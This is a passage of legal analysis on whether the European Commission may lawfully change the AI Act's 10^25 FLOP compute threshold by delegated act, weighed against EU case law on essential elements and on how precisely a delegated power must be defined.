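Den Heijer and Tauschinsky (2013), in *Where Human Rights Meet Administrative Law*, read the older cases as mainly protecting the basic law from indirect amendment. The Court compared the Commission's rule with the basic law to see whether the rule altered or disregarded that law's core. It seldom explained in general terms what belongs to the core.

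### Boarding ships at sea

The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012), in Case C-355/10, *Parliament v Council*, annulled a measure because of the kind of decision it contained. The case concerned the Schengen Borders Code, the EU law on border controls, which required guards to prevent unauthorised crossings and apprehend people who crossed illegally. The Code also allowed additional surveillance measures, as long as they added only non-essential elements.

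On that basis the Commission drafted rules for joint operations at sea coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. Guards could stop, board, search and seize ships, apprehend the people on board, and take them to another country. A second part, which the Council later labelled non-binding guidelines, covered rescue at sea and where to land the people rescued. It gave priority to landing them in the country their ship had sailed from.

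Few of those involved thought these were minor details. Den Heijer and Tauschinsky report that a working group of member states, Frontex, the UN refugee agency and the International Organization for Migration could not agree on refugee law, Frontex's role or disembarkation. The committee of member-state representatives then failed to back the draft. In Parliament, 336 members voted to block it and 253 voted against, but a veto needed a majority of all members, so the motion failed. The Council adopted the rules in April 2010, and Parliament asked the Court to annul them.

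The Court held that classifying an element of a law as essential must rest on objective factors that a court can review, taking account of the particular field. It rejected the Council's argument that the legislature could decide this on its own.

The Court then gave two reasons why these rules were essential. First, giving guards enforcement powers requires political choices between conflicting interests, and the powers could vary greatly depending on those choices. The use of force, for example, might be compulsory, subject to authorisation or forbidden. Boarding a foreign ship could also interfere with the sovereignty of its flag state. Second, apprehending people and seizing vessels could interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved.

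The Code had not settled these questions, since it described the guards' duties only in the abstract and contained no rules on what they could do to people they apprehended. Calling the new rules "guidelines" made no difference, because every operational plan had to include them. The Court annulled the whole decision but kept its effects in place until new rules could replace it.

Three weeks later, the Council's lawyers sent the member states' ambassadors a note on the concept of essential elements, *Judgment of the Court of Justice of 5 September 2012* (Council of the European Union, 2012). The Commission proposed a new regulation in April 2013.

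### The test since 2012

Since that judgment, a provision has been essential if adopting it requires the legislature to make a political choice between conflicting interests, or if it permits serious interference with fundamental rights. A court decides this from objective factors, such as the content of the law and the nature of the field.

Not every effect on rights is serious enough to involve an essential element. Den Heijer and Tauschinsky point out that the Court referred to the *extent* of the interference, which implies that minor interference can be left to the executive. The Court confirmed this in a later case about Europol, the EU's police agency. According to Chamon, it rejected Parliament's suggestion that a measure touches essential elements whenever it affects human rights.

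It was less clear that the 2012 test would apply to delegated acts, because the Council had adopted the border rules under a procedure that predates Article 290. Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the Court in the case, thought the notion of an essential element would need to be reassessed. Article 290 requires the legislature to specify the limits of each delegation, and he thought the legislature would define the essential elements by doing so. Den Heijer and Tauschinsky doubted that this made the judgment irrelevant, because the Court's reasoning rested on the difference between legislative and executive decisions.

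In *Czech Republic v Commission* (2017), which Chamon analyses, the Court applied the political-choice test to delegated acts under Article 290. The Commission had required member states to set up independent bodies to check providers of traffic and parking information. The Court held that this did not require a political choice, because the bodies could only collect information and write reports. It also held that the requirement did not significantly affect the providers, who only had to identify themselves, describe their service and declare that they complied.

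The General Court had reached the same result by reasoning that the Commission had stayed within its empowerment and therefore could not have touched an essential element. The Court of Justice called this an error. Chamon illustrates the difference between the two questions by imagining bodies with power to search premises and impose fines. Such bodies might fit the empowerment, but only the legislature could create them. For the AI Act, the Commission would therefore have to show both that "thresholds" in Article 51(3) covers 10^25 and that changing this figure does not touch an essential element.

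"Political choice" remains a loose standard. Almost any rule that costs someone money involves some weighing of interests, and the Court has not explained how much weighing makes a choice political. Both sides of the argument about the 10^25 threshold can therefore cite the same judgments.

### The argument that 10^25 is essential

The argument for leaving the number to the legislature has four premises:

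1. A provision is essential if adopting it requires a political choice between conflicting interests.
2. The 10^25 figure determines which providers start out with the duties of Article 55 and the risk of a fine for breaching them.
3. Choosing those providers means weighing their costs against the safety of the public, which is a political choice.
4. Parliament and the Council treated it as one, because they bargained over the figure in the final negotiations.

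The first premise omits a qualification. The Court reserves political choices "falling within the responsibilities of the European Union legislature", and without those words the test would leave almost nothing to delegate. Even the export deposit in *Köster* balanced the interests of traders against the management of the market. So a conflict of interests makes an element essential only if it is important enough to need the legislature and the legislature has not already resolved it.

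The claim that the threshold determines who bears the duties is largely correct. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, and a provider above it can contest the classification, but the threshold will probably settle the classification of most models. At the upper end of the forecasts by Erben and colleagues, the choice of threshold also determines whether the regime covers a few leading developers or much of the industry.

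Changing the threshold does not necessarily interfere seriously with rights. Raising it would relieve providers of duties, but providers newly covered by a lower threshold could invoke their freedom to conduct a business under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Adversarial testing and incident reporting are much more burdensome than the declarations in the Czech case. But they are not comparable to detention at sea, and the Court accepted the farm penalties even though Germany had invoked fundamental rights. The fines are severe, but the legislature set them in Article 101, and a new threshold would not change them.

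The premise about weighing costs against safety is the strongest of the four. The powers of border guards could vary significantly with the political choice behind them, and so can the size of the systemic-risk class. That size depends on whether the threshold follows a fixed level of capability or the largest training runs, which Erben and colleagues treat as a policy choice within a technical task.

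In *Dyson*, the Court likewise found that even the choice between a full and an empty receptacle in a vacuum cleaner test involved an essential element. In *DK Recycling* (2016), on the EU's emissions trading scheme, a German company wanted extra free emission allowances because of undue hardship, and argued that the Commission should have provided for such cases. The General Court thought the Commission could have done so, because the exceptions would be rare. The Court of Justice held that it could not, because the legislature had chosen to allocate free allowances by harmonised rules for each sector, partly to avoid distorting competition, and case-by-case exceptions would conflict with that choice. Advocate General Mengozzi had advised the Court that even a provision for exceptional cases may affect the general scheme of a law.

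Chamon agrees that the basis for allocating free allowances is a political choice, but doubts that every possible hardship clause would contradict it. In his view, that depends on how the Commission would have written the clause. The same objection applies to an absolute ban on changing the 10^25 threshold, because even if the threshold reflects a political choice, not every change to it would contradict that choice.

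The sheep premium case is an imperfect analogy for the Commission's power to change the threshold. If the Commission may create penalties for farmers, it seems odd that it could not adjust a figure in a law that provides for adjustment. But those penalties applied only to farmers who had joined a scheme and broken its rules, whereas the threshold determines who is subject to the rules at all. That makes setting the threshold closer to a fundamental policy choice than imposing a surcharge is.

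The bargaining over the AI Act is only limited evidence that the compute threshold is an essential element. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose AI models and no compute threshold, so the figure came out of the legislative process. The rules for these models were also among the last points negotiators settled in December 2023. Mengozzi would have given this some weight, since his definition of essential elements included sensitive or controversial issues. The Court did not adopt that part of his definition and instead asked what kind of choice the rules required. Controversy is also an imperfect sign of importance, since politicians sometimes fight over details and pass important provisions without debate.

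Parliament and the Council agreed on the threshold in the same negotiations that produced Article 51(3), which lets the Commission change it by delegated act. The negotiating history therefore cannot establish that they wanted the threshold changed only by new legislation. Article 51(3) also cannot establish that the threshold is non-essential, because the Court of Justice does not treat the legislature's classification as decisive.

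If 10^25 is itself essential, even a change to 1.1 × 10^25 is unlawful, and the part of Article 51(3) that concerns paragraph 2 is invalid. A court would then have to hold that the legislature could not delegate the updating of a figure it expected to go out of date. Chamon describes the Court's earlier rulings on delegation as generally hands-off, leaving the system largely to the political institutions. He names Kollmeyer, Ritleng and Craig among the scholars this disappointed, and van der Mei and Bradley among the more sympathetic. The Court has been stricter about how the Commission uses a power than about the legislature's decision to grant it, so it is more likely to rule against a particular new threshold than against the empowerment.

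### The argument that 10^25 is a detail

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. The legislature made the main political choice in Articles 3(64), 3(65) and 51(1), where it decided to regulate models with high-impact capabilities more strictly because of their systemic risks.
2. It also settled what follows from classification, including the duties and the fines.
3. The number only triggers a presumption, which a provider can rebut.
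4. Keeping the number current is technical work.

The definitions contain most of what is essential. They identify the models that worried the legislature and explain why, without mentioning compute. In the terms of the 1992 judgment, they give concrete shape to the policy, and the 10^25 threshold helps to apply it. A Commission act that replaced that number would not change the definitions.

However, the Code in the border case also stated general aims, and that was not enough. The difficulty for the AI Act is that Article 3(64) refers to "the most advanced" models, which could mean the best three or the best thirty. While benchmarks remain contested, the numerical threshold largely determines how far down the class extends. Anyone who claims that Article 3(64) has already settled the political question has to admit that it left this boundary vague.

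The AI Act's fixed consequences for systemic-risk models are a better answer to the border case. In that case, the legislature had not decided what guards could do to people, and the Council filled the gap with coercive powers. In the AI Act, the legislature decided what a provider of a systemic-risk model must do, who supervises it and how large the fine can be. A delegated act on the threshold would change how many providers are subject to these rules, without adding duties or giving officials new powers. A court would probably find this difference the most persuasive.

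The rebuttable presumption supports the Commission's position less than its supporters suggest. A provider must show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, which implies that most rebuttals should fail. The burden of proof also matters when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose a hundred models lie between the old threshold and a new, higher one, and the AI Office can examine ten a year. Under the old threshold, all hundred are classified as posing systemic risk unless their providers rebut the presumption. If the threshold rises, ninety would go unexamined in the first year, whatever their capabilities. Changing the threshold for the presumption would therefore come close, in practice, to changing which models the category covers.

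The presumption helps the Commission's legal case because it is a means of identifying models that meet the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and changing the number does not change that condition. As long as the new number still serves to identify high-impact capabilities, it adds no new reason for putting a model in the class. The hardship clause in *DK Recycling*, by contrast, would have added a reason for free allowances that the legislature had left out.

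Updating the threshold is only partly technical. Estimating the compute of the largest training runs and measuring how fast it grows are technical tasks, but deciding whether the threshold should follow those runs or a fixed level of danger is not. Whether an update touches an essential element therefore depends on how one reads Article 51(3). If the legislature chose a threshold that follows the largest runs, as the wording suggests, the Commission mainly has to decide how far below them to set it. If the legislature left that choice open, the Commission would have to make it, which looks much more like the weighing of interests that the Court reserved for the legislature in 2012.

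Some leeway would remain even then, depending on the field. Chamon contrasts the common agricultural policy, where the Court has allowed the Commission wide powers, with border control, where human rights weigh more heavily. The AI Act partly regulates the market for a fast-moving technology, which favours wide powers, but its definition of systemic risk covers public health, safety and fundamental rights, which favours narrower ones. In 2013 den Heijer and Tauschinsky could not tell whether the Court would be strict only on policing and borders. In *DK Recycling*, the Court applied the political-choice test to a scheme of tradable emission allowances, which suggests that its strictness extends beyond those fields.

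### Testing a new number against the old choice

Chamon criticises the Court for looking only at the legislative act in *DK Recycling* and only at the Commission's act in the Czech case. He recommends examining the aims and content of the legislative act, then the content of the Commission's act, and then how the two relate. This approach suits the AI Act better than asking whether the 10^25 threshold is essential in the abstract, because it allows that some new thresholds may be consistent with the legislature's choice and others may not.

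The law aims to put the most advanced models under stricter rules, so a tenfold increase in the threshold to 10^26 FLOP can be judged against the size of the largest training runs. If those runs used about 10^25 FLOP when the legislature agreed on the figure, the threshold was then roughly level with the frontier. At the growth rates in the previous section's table, the largest runs three years later would use 64 to 125 times the original threshold, and 6 to 13 times a threshold of 10^26.

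On these figures, if the threshold rose to 10^26, the class would still include models further below the frontier than it did in 2023, so it would be hard to say that the Commission had undone the legislature's choice. If anything, the class has moved away from that choice because nobody has updated the threshold. The legislature imposed the duties on models whose capabilities match the most advanced ones, and the threshold was its estimate of where those models began. This would be the reply to competitors, who could object that a provider now escapes duties the legislature imposed on it.

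The calculation depends on the assumption that the class should follow the frontier. If it should cover a fixed level of dangerous capability, the same increase would move the threshold in the wrong direction. The Commission could still defend the increase by citing the comparison with other models in Article 3(64). It could not easily defend a threshold above every existing model, because the presumption would then apply to nobody and the Commission would have reversed the legislature's decision to include it in the Act.

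The re-enactment of the delegation in July 2026 is weak evidence that the numerical threshold is non-essential. Even if Parliament and the Council had deliberately confirmed that the number was a detail, their opinion could not bind the Court. In 2012 the Court ruled for Parliament even though Parliament had failed to block the contested rules. The re-enactment has some value under Mengozzi's view that an element is essential if the legislature has reserved it for itself, because the legislature had a second opportunity to reserve the number and did not take it.

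## Whether the power is defined precisely enough

Article 290 TFEU also requires the legislative act to explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. This specificity requirement applies even when the legislature delegates only a minor detail.

Suppose the AI Act empowered the Commission to change the two-week notification period in Article 52 "as appropriate", with no further conditions. The length of that period is a minor matter, so the power would probably pass the essential-elements test. It would still be too vague, because nobody could tell whether the Commission might cut the period to a day or extend it to a year, or for what reasons. A power to suspend all fines for small companies for exactly two years would be clearly defined, but the decision to spare a whole group of companies probably belongs to the legislature.

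### Two rules that courts have mixed up

The specificity requirement obliges the legislature to define the power and the Commission to stay within that definition. Volpato links the two duties in *Towards a Legal Framework for the Delegation of Powers*. Clear limits allow courts to tell when the Commission has exceeded its power, and the more precisely the legislature drafts the empowerment, the more closely courts can review the Commission's use of it.

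According to Chamon, the legal scholar Kollmeyer thinks the Court of Justice often neglected the specificity requirement. Kollmeyer's one exception is a judgment on smoke flavourings for food, but Chamon adds that the Court was mainly deciding whether the law had the right basis in the treaties. Lawyers also disagree about how the specificity requirement relates to the essential-elements rule. Advocate General Kokott once treated the essential-elements rule as following from the specificity requirement, while the scholar Hofmann counts the objectives, content, scope and duration of a delegation among the essential elements. On Hofmann's view, a vague delegation would breach both rules.

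Chamon thinks the Court confused the rules in *Dyson* when it treated the vacuum cleaner test as a matter of essential elements. The directive required energy labels to show consumption during use, and the Commission departed from that objective by relying on tests with an empty receptacle. In Chamon's view, that departure was enough to decide the issue, whether or not the objective was also essential.

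A claimant could challenge a new compute threshold in the same way, by arguing that the number is unrelated to the state of the art and that the Commission therefore departed from the objective in Article 51(3). The claimant would not have to prove that 10^25 is an essential element.

### *Czech Republic v Commission*

The Court of Justice separated the two rules most clearly in *Czech Republic v Commission*, Case C-696/15 P. The dispute arose from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2010/40/EU* (2010) on intelligent transport systems, which apply information technology to road traffic. The directive empowers the Commission to adopt delegated acts "as regards specifications". As Chamon explains, a specification could contain "requirements, procedures or any other relevant rules", and the last four words, taken alone, cover almost anything.

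Other parts of the directive narrowed the power. The Commission had to follow Annex II's principles and Article 6, which described the kinds of provision a specification could contain. It also had to adopt a separate delegated act for each "priority action". According to the directive's recitals, it was to check specifications against the Annex II principles before adopting them, and initially give priority to four main areas.

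The Commission used this power to require that independent bodies check providers of traffic and parking information. The Czech government objected that Article 6 did not mention such bodies.

The General Court thought it sufficient that the Commission, with its wide discretion, considered the bodies necessary for the objectives of the delegation. The Court of Justice called this an error of law, because Article 290 also limits a delegation by its content, scope and duration. A measure can serve the objective of a power and still not be covered by it. The Commission had argued that the legislature may define the content of a delegation "generally or else in detail", as long as it does not delegate essential elements. That position is hard to maintain after the judgment, since the Court treated the definition of the power as a separate limit.

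The Czech government lost anyway. Article 6 allowed "organisational provisions" describing the "procedural obligations" of those involved, and the Court held that this wording covered the duty to designate a supervisory body. This is a generous reading, because a power to describe procedural obligations does not obviously include a power to make every member state designate an authority.

The judgment gives less support to vague empowerments than this outcome suggests. The Czech government challenged only the Commission's regulations, not the directive, so nobody asked the Court whether "any other relevant rules" was too vague for Article 290. Chamon also notes that the Court did not explicitly rely on that phrase. He contrasts it with the Commission's internal guidelines, which rule out vague formulations and require the legislature to describe precisely the powers it delegates.

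When Parliament and the Council later revised the directive, they required the Commission to adopt a working programme by 21 December 2024, according to the text that EU Monitor reproduces. The programme had to list the types of data that the Commission was considering adding to or removing from an annex by delegated act. The AI Act contains no such duty for the compute threshold.

### Article 51(3) against the four requirements

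**Objectives.** The Commission may change the thresholds so that they "reflect the state of the art". This objective is explicit and excludes some reasons for a change, such as cost. But the two readings of "state of the art" can justify thresholds anywhere from about 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, so the objective defines the reason for a change much more precisely than the resulting threshold.

The content of the power is precise for the 10^25 figure, because the Commission may amend a threshold and paragraph 2 contains only one. In this respect Article 51(3) is narrower than the transport directive, which let the Commission write new rules of many kinds. The power to "supplement benchmarks and indicators" is looser. Article 51 does not name any benchmarks, and the Act does not specify which abilities they should measure, how many there should be or how the Commission should combine them. If someone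 challenged Article 51(3) for vagueness, the part on benchmarks would be easier to attack than the part on compute.

The power covers the thresholds in Article 51 but not the definitions, duties or fines. However, the legislature set no minimum or maximum value for the thresholds and no limit on the size or frequency of changes. On the wording alone, the Commission could raise the threshold a thousandfold in one act or change it three times in a year.

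Some outer limits follow from the rest of the Act. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is a general-purpose AI model. If the systemic-risk threshold fell that far, the presumption would cover nearly every general-purpose model, and the separate class for the most advanced ones would serve no purpose. If the threshold were above the training compute of every existing model, the presumption would cover none of them. But the largest training runs now probably exceed 10^26 FLOP, so these limits are more than three orders of magnitude apart. They would rule out an absurd threshold but wouldn't help in choosing between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26.

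Whether the missing limits belong under content or scope makes little practical difference. Chamon notes that the Commission's guidelines discuss objectives, content and scope together, and that Kollmeyer thinks a broad notion of content includes scope.

The duration requirement causes the least trouble. The power lasts five years and renews unless Parliament or the Council objects. Five years is the usual term, according to *Use of delegated acts in European legislation*, an explanation by KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety and standards. The term limits how long the Commission holds the power, but not how often it may use it.

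### How other EU laws delegate thresholds

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under Article 33, the Commission must adjust this number when the EU's population "increases or decreases at least by 5 %" compared with 2020 or with the year of the last adjustment. The Commission must set the new number so that it "corresponds to 10 % of the Union's population", rounded to whole millions. The EU had about 447 million inhabitants in 2020. If the population reached 470 million, the threshold would become 47 million, and the Commission could not choose 46 or 50.

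Article 33 of the DSA fixes when the Commission must act, in which direction and by how much. The Commission has more freedom over the method for counting users, which it may lay down in a separate delegated act. That method later led to the litigation over the DSA's supervisory fees.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates large platforms that act as "gatekeepers" between businesses and consumers. Article 3 resembles the compute presumption, because a company that meets certain figures is presumed to be a gatekeeper but may argue otherwise. The figures include 45 million monthly end users in the EU and either a turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion. The Commission may adopt delegated acts "specifying the methodology for determining whether the quantitative thresholds" are met, and may adjust that methodology to "market and technological developments", but it has no power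 to change the figures.

The AI Act nearly reverses this arrangement. The Commission may change the 10^25 figure, but Article 51(3) probably does not let it make binding rules on what counts as training compute. Article 53(5) does allow delegated acts on measurement and calculation methods, but for the technical documentation that providers must keep, not for classifying models.

The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), a 2012 law on derivatives, gives the Commission more freedom to set thresholds than the AI Act does. Companies whose positions in certain derivatives exceed "clearing thresholds" must put trades through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and covers the loss if one of them defaults. EMIR doesn't specify figures for these thresholds. Under the original Article 10, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) drafts technical standards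 with the thresholds, "taking into account the systemic relevance of the sum of net positions and exposures", and the Commission adopts them as delegated acts. The first standards set thresholds of €1 billion for some classes of derivatives and €3 billion for others. Since 2019, ESMA has had to review the thresholds at least every two years.

| Provision | What the Commission may change | What the legislature specified |
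|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 33 | The number of users | A 5% population change as the trigger and 10% of the population as the result |
| DMA, Article 3 | The method of counting | All the thresholds |
| EMIR, Article 10 | The clearing thresholds, on ESMA's draft | The systemic relevance of positions as the criterion, and regular reviews |
| AI Act, Article 51(3) | The compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators | The state of the art as the aim, and 10^25 FLOP as the starting figure |

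The legislature set firmer limits in Article 6 of the AI Act than in Article 51(3). Article 6 lets the Commission change the conditions under which a system in a sensitive field escapes the high-risk rules, but every change requires "concrete and reliable evidence", and none may "decrease the overall level of protection" that the Act provides for health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 51(3) has no such safeguard, so nothing in its wording prevents the Commission from raising the threshold even if the public would be less well protected. The legislature may have wanted the Commission to have more freedom over compute, or the negotiators, who added the chapter on general-purpose models late, may have spent less time on it.

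### An open power in a technical field

These comparisons support the view that Article 51(3) is unusually open for a power to change a threshold that the legislature wrote into the law. The DSA's formula leaves the Commission almost no choice, and the DMA gives it no such power. EMIR is the best counterexample, but it also assigns the drafting to an expert agency, names a criterion and requires regular reviews. Under EU law, that agency's technical standards also "shall not imply strategic decisions or policy choices". Under the AI Act, the Commission prepares the draft and consults experts, but their advice is not binding.

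Article 51(3) is less exceptional when compared with the power the Court accepted in the transport case. That power left the Commission to choose which rules to write, whereas Article 51(3) leaves it to choose only the size of one number. Providers know that a delegated act on the compute threshold can move them into or out of the systemic-risk class, and they know which duties follow. The Czech government could hardly have guessed from the directive that it would have to designate a supervisory body. However, the AI Act has more serious consequences, since the duties in Article 55 go far beyond the declarations in the transport case.

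Some of the vagueness also comes from what is being regulated. A formula works well for the DSA because the EU population changes slowly and statisticians publish it every year. No public body publishes the compute used in every large training run, and a ceiling that looked generous in 2023 could have been obsolete by 2026. If the legislature had allowed changes only up to 10^26 FLOP, the Commission would soon have needed a new law, which the delegation was meant to avoid.

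The speed of the technology explains why the legislature did not write a formula, but not why it set no limits at all. It could have capped each change at a factor of ten or required a yearly review. It could also have clarified the aim by saying whether the threshold should follow the largest training runs, without losing any flexibility.

The Court may still be satisfied with a general aim. In the Europol case, it accepted that the Council could list the non-EU countries with which the police agency could cooperate, even though cooperation might involve transfers of personal data, because the legislature had sufficiently framed the power. The case is only an indirect guide because it concerned implementing powers, which are not subject to Article 290's specificity requirement.

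Article 290 requires a defined power as well as political control, so it is not enough that Parliament and the Council can block any threshold. They also use that control sparingly, having objected to a total of 15 delegated acts and never revoked a delegation by the end of 2020.

Even so, a court that found Article 51(3) too loose could more easily interpret it narrowly than declare it invalid. EU courts interpret legislation consistently with the treaties where its wording allows. The Court could hold that "state of the art" refers to the most advanced models, as the definition of high-impact capabilities already suggests. The threshold would then have to follow those models, and a judge could compare a new threshold with the largest training runs. On this reading the compute part of Article 51(3) is probably specific enough, but the Commission could not lower the threshold merely to keep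 covering models with the capabilities of 2023.

The treaty requires the legislative act to define the power, so the Commission could not fix an imprecise definition by promising in a delegated act to change the threshold only once a year or by no more than a factor of ten. Such a promise would make its conduct more predictable, but the Commission could drop it in its next delegated act.

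## How EU courts have treated Commission acts that moved a limit or a category

No court has ruled on a compute threshold yet, but EU courts have reviewed Commission acts that loosened a car emission limit, chose an unrealistic test for vacuum cleaners, put nuclear power on a list of green investments and fixed a method for counting TikTok's users. The nuclear power act was the most controversial, but it was the only one upheld on its merits.

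### Vacuum cleaners with an empty receptacle

A 2010 EU directive required labels showing buyers how much energy a product consumes "during use", and left the details for each type of product to delegated acts. In 2013 the Commission adopted the act for vacuum cleaners and based the energy rating on tests with an empty dust receptacle. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, considered this unfair because cleaners with bags perform worse as the bag fills, and the tests did not show that drop in performance.

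The Commission's reason was that a test for a label should give the same result in every laboratory, and it doubted that tests with a dust-loaded receptacle did. Its regulation provided for a review, within five years, of whether testing with a partly loaded receptacle would be feasible. In 2015 the General Court accepted this reason. It treated the case as a complaint about how the Commission had used its discretion, looked only for a manifest error and found none.

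Dyson appealed and won before the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dyson v Commission* (2017). The Court held that the General Court had answered the wrong question, because Dyson had argued that the Commission lacked the *power* to choose this test. The limits of the Commission's power are a separate legal question from how much discretion the law gives it, and judges must first check that the Commission stayed within those limits.

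The Court then held that the essential element was the requirement that consumers learn about consumption during use, not the receptacle itself. It called this requirement the essential objective of the directive and a political choice of the legislature. Testing with an empty receptacle was unlawful because it failed this requirement. The Commission should have used a method as close as possible to real conditions, with the receptacle filled to a certain level, as long as the results remained scientifically valid. The Commission had only supplemented the directive, but this did not matter because neither a power to supplement nor a power to amend allows it to disregard an essential element.

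The Court sent the case back because the General Court had misstated Dyson's evidence on whether other laboratories could reproduce the loaded test. In 2018 the General Court annulled the regulation without having to settle that dispute. It found that testing with an empty receptacle was alone "sufficient to conclude" that the Commission had disregarded an essential element (quoted in Courthouse News).

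This reasoning is less of a problem for the compute threshold than it may seem. Training compute is also an imperfect proxy for what the law is meant to capture, but the legislature chose that proxy in Article 51(2), so the Commission can't be accused of measuring the wrong thing if it only replaces the number.

Benchmarks are more open to this kind of challenge. The Commission could adopt an index of exam questions and short programming tasks because those tests are cheap and easy to repeat. If the most advanced models stood out mainly in long tasks that require software tools, the index would miss the capabilities that Article 3(64) refers to, much as testing vacuum cleaners with an empty receptacle missed the effect of dust. The Commission would have to show that it had picked the most realistic method that still gave valid results, and the difficulty of testing long tasks would not be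 enough on its own.

The Court also assessed the regulation on the facts and law at the time of its adoption. On that approach, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that reflected the state of the art when adopted would not become unlawful a year later merely because the largest training runs had grown. A claimant who thought the threshold was out of date would have to sue the Commission for failing to update it.

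Dyson sued in October 2013 and waited about five years for the annulment. It then claimed damages, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) dismissed the claim because the choice of test was not a sufficiently serious breach of EU law. A provider that spent heavily on complying with Article 55 because of an unlawfully low threshold could therefore get the threshold annulled and still not recover the money.

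### Euro 6 on the road

The car case is the closest to the compute threshold, because the Commission replaced a numerical limit in a law with a looser one. The Euro 6 standard, set in a 2007 regulation of Parliament and the Council, contains limits on the nitrogen oxides that new cars may emit, including one of 80 milligrams per kilometre. Laboratory tests had failed to show how much cars emit in real driving, and rigged software could defeat them, so the Commission introduced road tests.

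The Commission also multiplied the limits by correction coefficients for those tests, to allow for statistical and technical uncertainties. The 80 mg limit became 168 mg (2.1 times the original) for a transitional period and 120 mg (1.5 times) after that. Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which had restricted traffic to reduce air pollution, asked the General Court to annul the change.

The cities won at first instance (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*, 2018). The court held that the Commission could determine procedures, tests and requirements for approving types of vehicle, but could not amend the limits, which were an essential element. The 2007 regulation also required cars to respect the limits in real driving, so the Commission could not argue that a road test was a separate matter. The court accepted that technical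 constraints might justify some adjustment, but with a gap this large, nobody could tell from the test whether a car met Euro 6.

The General Court annulled the provision with the looser limits and left the rest of the testing rules in place. It kept the annulled provision in effect for up to twelve months after the end of any appeal, so that the authorities could change the law.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice overturned everything the cities had won. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022), the regulation did not directly concern the three cities, so the General Court should have dismissed their actions as inadmissible. The looser limits therefore remained in force.

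The General Court's views on essential elements have no legal force because the Court of Justice set aside the judgment that contained them. It did not reject those views, since it decided the case on standing alone. A claimant with standing could still make the same argument but could not cite the case as settled law.

The reasoning that the Commission may not undermine the legislature's requirement through its choice of test also appears in *Dyson*, which still stands. Opponents of a new compute threshold would most like to use the claim that a numerical limit is itself essential, but that claim has no such support.

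Even if the General Court was right about the emission limits, the 10^25 FLOP threshold works differently. The 80 mg limit is itself the obligation, so a car that emits 110 mg breaks it but would pass the road test under the looser limit of 120 mg. Raising the compute threshold would only remove the presumption for models that fall below the new figure, and their capabilities could still put them in the systemic-risk class.

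A tenfold increase in the AI Act's compute threshold would not necessarily be unlawful just because the General Court found an increase by a factor of 2.1 too large for the nitrogen oxides limit. 80 mg of nitrogen oxides does the same damage in every year, so any loosening of that limit lets cars pollute more than the legislature wanted. The AI Act's high-impact standard, however, rises as the most advanced models improve. At the growth rates in the study by Erben and colleagues, the largest training runs grew far more than tenfold in the three years after the political agreement on the Act.

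Providers can only estimate their training compute, so the Commission might want to raise the threshold to leave a margin for error. The judgment weighs against that justification because such a margin would closely resemble the correction coefficients. The margin would also have little to do with the state of the art.

### A pesticide exemption that Parliament stopped

Parliament can block an act that exceeds the Commission's power before anyone challenges it in court. In October 2017 it blocked, on that ground, the Commission's criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with the hormone system, in pesticides. Sweden had earlier sued over the Commission's delay in adopting the equivalent criteria for biocidal products.

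The EU's 2009 pesticide regulation in principle bars active substances with harmful endocrine-disrupting properties, and the Commission had to write the criteria for recognising them. The Commission's draft exempted substances that attack the hormone systems of the pests they target, such as some insecticides that disturb insect growth. Parliament objected that the Commission had exceeded its powers, because the power to write scientific criteria did not include exempting substances that met them. The Commission removed the exemption and adopted the rest of the criteria in 2018.

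No court examined Parliament's legal argument, but it resembles the reasoning in *Dyson*. The legislature had defined a group of substances by their effects, and the Commission wanted to exclude some of them because of their intended use. A delegated act under the AI Act that raised the threshold to 10^26 only for open-source models, or only for models intended for research, would have the same weakness. The state of the art would not justify applying different presumptions to two equally capable models.

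Parliament made its 2017 objection under an older procedure that required a legal reason, such as a breach of the Commission's powers. Under Article 290, Parliament can object simply because it dislikes the result. It could therefore reject a lawful compute threshold, so its objection would be weaker evidence of illegality than the 2017 one was.

### Nuclear power in the green taxonomy

The EU's Taxonomy Regulation of 2020 determines which economic activities investors may count as environmentally sustainable. Under Article 3, an activity must contribute substantially to an environmental objective such as climate protection, do no significant harm to the other objectives, respect minimum safeguards and comply with technical screening criteria. The Commission writes those criteria by delegated act. In March 2022 it added criteria for fossil gas and for three nuclear activities: early stages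 of advanced reactor technologies, new power plants, and electricity production in existing ones.

Austria sued, arguing among other things that whether nuclear power belongs in the taxonomy is an essential matter, because the question is political and member states disagree about it. It also argued that including nuclear power interfered with financial firms' rights to property and to conduct a business.

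The General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. According to the published extracts of *Autriche c. Commission* (2025), the legislature had already settled the essential elements, in particular the environmental objectives, the conditions in Article 3 and the requirements for the screening criteria. It had excluded only electricity from solid fossil fuels, such as coal, and left the regulation open to any other technology that met the conditions. The Court therefore found that deciding that certain nuclear activities met them was not an essential matter.

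The General Court gave two further reasons that fit the AI Act well. It said that the Commission could adapt the criteria as technology developed, and that the legislature could not be expected to list every existing or planned technology, since the law would soon be out of date. It also rejected the argument about controversy, because Article 290 reserves the *essential* elements of an area for the legislature, not its political and controversial ones. Austria had asserted serious consequences for fundamental rights but offered no evidence of them.

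The General Court's remark that disagreement alone does not make an element essential weakens one of the arguments for treating 10^25 as essential, which is that governments fought over it. The remark is also hard to reconcile with some academic readings of the earlier cases. A month before the judgment, Palumbo (2025) argued in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* that the legislature should not let other bodies decide "controversial problems where opinions and approaches diverge". Palumbo's main concern was the management of systemic risks under the AI Act and the DSA, where the Commission and companies have to interpret terms such as "public security" and weigh them against fundamental rights. Much of that argument survives the judgment, because the General Court confirmed that weighing divergent interests can make an element essential.

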